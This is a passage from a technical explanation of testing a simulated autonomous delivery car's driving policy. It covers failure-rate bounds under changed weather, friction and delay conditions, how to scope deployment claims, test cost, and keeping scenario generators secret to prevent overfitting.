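| Brakes at 70–85% | 2,000 | 7 | 1 | 0.92% |
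| Delay of 0.3–0.5 s | 2,000 | 10 | 1 | 1.1% |
| Friction of 0.25–0.40 | 2,000 | 141 | 9 | 9.1% |
| All three changes together | 2,000 | 290 | 20 | 17.7% |

The crash rate is 1.65% on wet nights and zero on the training street. The evaluation gap is therefore 1.65 percentage points, and with 95% confidence it is at least 0.7 points. With the longer delay, the car failed in only 0.55% of episodes, but the upper bound is still above the 1% limit, so we can't tell from the test whether the car meets it.

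The developer also runs a search that controls the van's movements, and finds that the car often hits a van that rolls backwards. Nobody knows how often vans do this, so the report describes the failure without giving it a rate. The other four trained policies fail in between 0.3% and 2.6% of wet-day episodes, which means that a retrained policy would need its own test. The report can now make this claim:

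> In simulation, version 1.0 fails in at most 1% of encounters with a van that pulls out ahead, on new one-way, single-lane streets with a speed limit of 30 km/h. This holds on dry days, dry nights and wet days, with friction of 0.40–0.90 and a delay of 0.1–0.3 seconds. It also holds with brakes at 70–85% if nothing else changes. The claim excludes wet nights, lower friction, longer delays and vans that roll backwards. We did not test snow, pedestrians, cyclists or two-way traffic.

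Once the car is in use, its logs show how often it leaves these conditions. If a share $s$ of encounters happens in untested conditions and $u$ is the bound for the tested ones, then

$$\text{overall failure rate}\le(1-s)\,u+s,$$

provided that the simulated bound also holds on real streets. If 2% of encounters happen in snow and the rest within the claim, the overall bound rises from 1% to almost 3%. The developer can test the car in snow or keep it off the road when it snows.

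Operators can also use the logs to check whether the simulated bound holds. If the true failure rate within the domain were 1%, the probability of 16 or more failures in 1,000 real encounters would be just under 5%. That many failures would be good grounds for withdrawing the claim, though a responsible operator would investigate well before then.

### Cost, strictness and secrecy

The nine tests take 21,000 episodes. At ten seconds per episode, they would occupy one simulator for 58 hours, or 100 simulators for 35 minutes. Training can take far more computing time: Curcio and colleagues needed over 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores for one quadrotor policy. Cost is a much stronger objection to tests on real machines, because every crash may destroy one. A developer who cannot run enough real trials has to make a weaker claim about real failure rates. Simulation can reduce the number of physical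 tests, but under the European Commission's 2022 regulation it cannot replace them all.

Broad tests may also reject useful policies. A delivery car that fails on ice could work well in a city that never freezes. To address this, Whiteson and colleagues distinguished fitting, which is desirable specialisation in the conditions of use, from overfitting, which is specialisation in the test at the expense of those conditions. The developer can therefore declare a narrow domain, and the EU regulation likewise omits any of its standard scenarios that fall outside the declared domain. A narrow domain helps only if the vehicle or its operator can tell when conditions fall outside it. The delivery car could easily detect a wet night, but it might not detect friction below 0.40 until it braked.

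If the scenario generator is public, developers can train on it without limit, and a policy can specialise in the generator's distribution even if the final test uses fresh scenarios. This is harmless if that distribution matches deployment, which testers can rarely guarantee. Whiteson and colleagues proposed having a neutral third party keep the distribution secret and give developers only a fixed set of sample environments. They thought this suited single events such as competitions, because the secret would be hard to keep for years. They also proposed publishing a distribution over distributions. For the delivery car, the tester might first draw a climate and then draw the weather for many episodes from that climate. This needs no secrecy but can take too many trials to be practical. A practical compromise is to publish the generator, choose new ranges and scenario seeds for each final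 test, and keep them secret until the test is over.

Average scores can also mislead when tasks measure reward on different scales, because one task can dominate the average. Whiteson and colleagues pooled three tasks whose rewards differed in this way. The configuration with the highest average score was significantly worse than another when they counted which of the two won in each environment. Counting wins avoids the scale problem, but it ignores how badly a configuration loses, which matters when losing means a crash.

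Failure rates share a common scale, but averaging them can still hide a high rate in one condition. If 5% of the delivery car's encounters happened on wet nights and the rest matched the ordinary test, its overall failure rate would be about 0.28%, well within the limit. On wet nights alone it would be 1.9%, almost twice the limit. Setting a limit for each condition reveals the problem, but a critic can always define a condition so narrowly that the policy fails every time, such as one street on one wet night with one badly placed van. The developer therefore has to name the conditions in advance and make each one broad enough to matter to someone deciding when and where to use the car.
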